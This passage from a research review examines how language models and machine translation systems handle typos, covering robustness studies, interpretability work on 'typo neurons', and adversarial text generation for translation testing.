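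Typos did less harm when the models translated from English than when they translated into it. The typos are in the source text, and the models usually handle English better than the other language. The difference was clearest for languages such as Armenian and Georgian.

Peters and Martins' slopes for swaps support this explanation. Tower and GPT-3.5 lose more when translating into English than out of it, for all four languages. OPUS, which was trained on translated sentence pairs instead of general text, loses less when translating into English for all four, and NLLB does for three. The effect therefore seems specific to language models, whose training text is often mostly English.

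Zhao and colleagues report that larger models lose a smaller share of their performance. With 10% typos, the average score over all the tasks fell by 9.9% for the smallest Gemma model, 5.7% for the medium one and 3.7% for the largest. But the larger models started from much higher scores, and each model lost between two and three points, so the percentages make the benefit of size look greater than it is.

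The averages for single languages are also noisy. Gemma's English score over all tasks rose from 56.4 to 57.5 when the text contained 10% typos, which is probably noise. Its Russian score fell from 57.3 to 50.5, which is much less likely to be due to chance. Neither instruction tuning nor adding more examples to the prompt made the models more robust.

### How both studies can be right

Peters and Martins compare large models with earlier, smaller ones, whereas Zhao and colleagues compare each model's results on misspelled text with its results on clean text. A model can be far more robust than OPUS and still get worse with every typo. Tower, for example, loses about 1.9 COMET points when one English word in ten has two letters swapped.

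The studies also cover different languages and models. Peters and Martins tested four languages besides English, all with plenty of training text, and their most robust system was a commercial one of unknown size. Zhao and colleagues included Armenian, Bengali, Georgian and Tamil, and one of their three model families, OLMo, was trained mainly on English. They did not test a small conventional translation model, so their results don't show whether language models resist typos better than such models do. Running OPUS and Gemma on the same misspelled sentences and scoring both with COMET would help show how far the two sets of results agree.

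Both studies misspell only the sentence to be translated. A person who uses a language model may also mistype the instruction, a separate problem that Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025) examine in *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*

### How a language model recovers the word

To cope with typos, subword models must somehow connect the fragments of a misspelled word with the intended word. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for this step inside Llama 2, the model from which Tower derives. They used two methods to break up words that are normally a single token. One kept the spelling but forced an unusual split, such as *ca* and *ts* for *cats*. The other added a typo, which usually makes the tokeniser split the word.

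They then compared the vector of the word's last fragment at each layer with the entries in the model's table of token vectors. If the closest entry was the one for the original word, the model had in effect reconstructed the word.

| Change to the word | Recovered at the best layer | Recovered in at least one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual split, correct spelling | over 80% | 93.2% |
| Typo | about 40% | 66% |

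This is close to the experiment proposed at the end of the section on byte-pair encoding, except that the language model was not translating. The model failed in fewer than a fifth of cases at the best layer when a word was only split unusually, but in about three-fifths when it contained a typo. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to come from the wrong letters, though the comparison is not exact because Kaplan and colleagues did not match the number of fragments in the two conditions.

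A model may also fail this test yet interpret the sentence correctly. Llama 2 processes text from left to right, so the vector of the misspelled word's last fragment contains no information about the words that follow. In "the loral newspaper", the model processes "newspaper" after *loral* and may still resolve the meaning then.

Kaplan and colleagues traced the steps in more detail for correctly spelled words of several tokens. In the first two layers, the last token attends heavily to the word's earlier tokens. The feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, then add a vector for the whole word. Kaplan and colleagues describe this as looking the word up in an internal lexicon. They could not recover 22.6% of such words at any layer, so the lexicon appears to have gaps.

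Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, searched for the parts of a model that repair typos. They gave ten language models definitions such as "a young swan" and asked for the word, here "cygnet". They kept only the definitions that the model could solve when spelled correctly, then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important words, as in "a youneg s5wan". For comparison, they also split the correct spelling into the same number of tokens as the typo.

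A neuron here is a single number that a feed-forward layer computes for each token. Tsuji and colleagues gave each neuron n the score

Δₙ = s(typo) − max(s(clean), s(split)),

where s is its average activation on each version of the text. A high score means that the neuron responds to the typo itself and not just to the extra tokens. They called the top 0.5% "typo neurons" and measured what happened to accuracy when they switched these off in three Gemma 2 models.

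| Model | Neurons switched off | Clean text | One typo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | none | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| | random | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| | typo neurons | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 9 billion | none | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| | random | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| | typo neurons | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 27 billion | none | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| | random | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| | typo neurons | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The larger models cope better with the typo. Every model starts at 1.00, so this comparison is fairer than one between average scores. The evidence for dedicated typo neurons is weaker. In all three models, switching them off lowered accuracy on clean text at least as much as on misspelled text. These neurons matter more than random ones, but apparently for reading words in general. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that they also process grammar and word forms.

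The attention heads that reacted most to typos spread their attention widely over the text. In the two larger models, switching these heads off did less harm than switching off random ones. If models repair typos as part of ordinary text processing, they could learn to do so without special training. That would fit Peters and Martins' results, but neither study of the models' internals tested translation.

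### The newest models

All the models in these studies are much weaker than the strongest systems of late 2026. GPT-3.5 dates from 2023, and the open models have at most 32 billion parameters. Apparently no one has published a test of how the newest models translate text with typos.

Recent related work does not show how far these models resist typos. The developers' report *GLM-5* (2026) includes a translation test with social media posts and literature, but it covers slang, wordplay and cultural references rather than typos. *Lius* (2026) gives a few examples of misspelled input to a model that translates into Kupang Malay, a language of eastern Indonesia, but too few to show how often the model translates such input correctly. In one example, the model correctly translated *emudian*, a misspelling of the Indonesian *kemudian* ("then"), as *abis itu*.

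Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, tested much newer models than GPT-3.5, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Their program uses gradients to replace tokens in an English text until it becomes hard to translate. It lowered the average score on xCOMET, a metric related to COMET, from 0.93 to 0.82. But the new text may not keep the original meaning. A sentence about the Iraq Study Group presenting a report became "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today." The method therefore produces harder test sentences for translators rather than misspellings that a model should still translate correctly.

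### Random typos and chosen edits

The typo tests in this section measure average losses from random errors. An attacker cares about the worst edit available. If a text allows N different edits and edit e causes a loss L(e), the two quantities are

average = (1/N) Σₑ L(e), worst case = maxₑ L(e).

A model can handle typos well on average and still fail very badly on the worst ones. Suppose one in every thousand single-letter flips reverses the meaning of a translation. A test set of random flips might then contain only one or two examples. But the 200-letter text in the section on HotFlip has about 12,000 possible flips, so about 12 would reverse the meaning of its translation, and an attacker who could try them all would find them.

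An average over sentences can also hide serious errors. GPT-3.5 lost an estimated 0.4 COMET points when one word in ten was misspelled, but this could mean that one translation in a hundred lost about 45 points and the rest lost nothing.

*Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) shows how much a search can add, although it rewrites whole sentences rather than editing letters. Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues first asked a language model to make English texts harder to translate into Italian, but the average COMET score, on a scale from 0 to 1, only moved from 0.63 to 0.64. They then trained the same model with rewards for rewrites that NLLB and an OPUS model translated badly, and the score fell to 0.48. The rewrites contained fewer grammatical errors than the originals, so bad grammar does not explain the fall.

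Some of these rewrites may be harder for any translator, since the trained model learned to favour idioms such as "low key" and "dead set". A search over single-letter edits would be a cleaner test of robustness, because a typo leaves the intended meaning unchanged. The attacks on smaller subword models described earlier suggest that such a search can find damaging edits, but they do not show how many exist for a system as robust to random typos as GPT-3.5.
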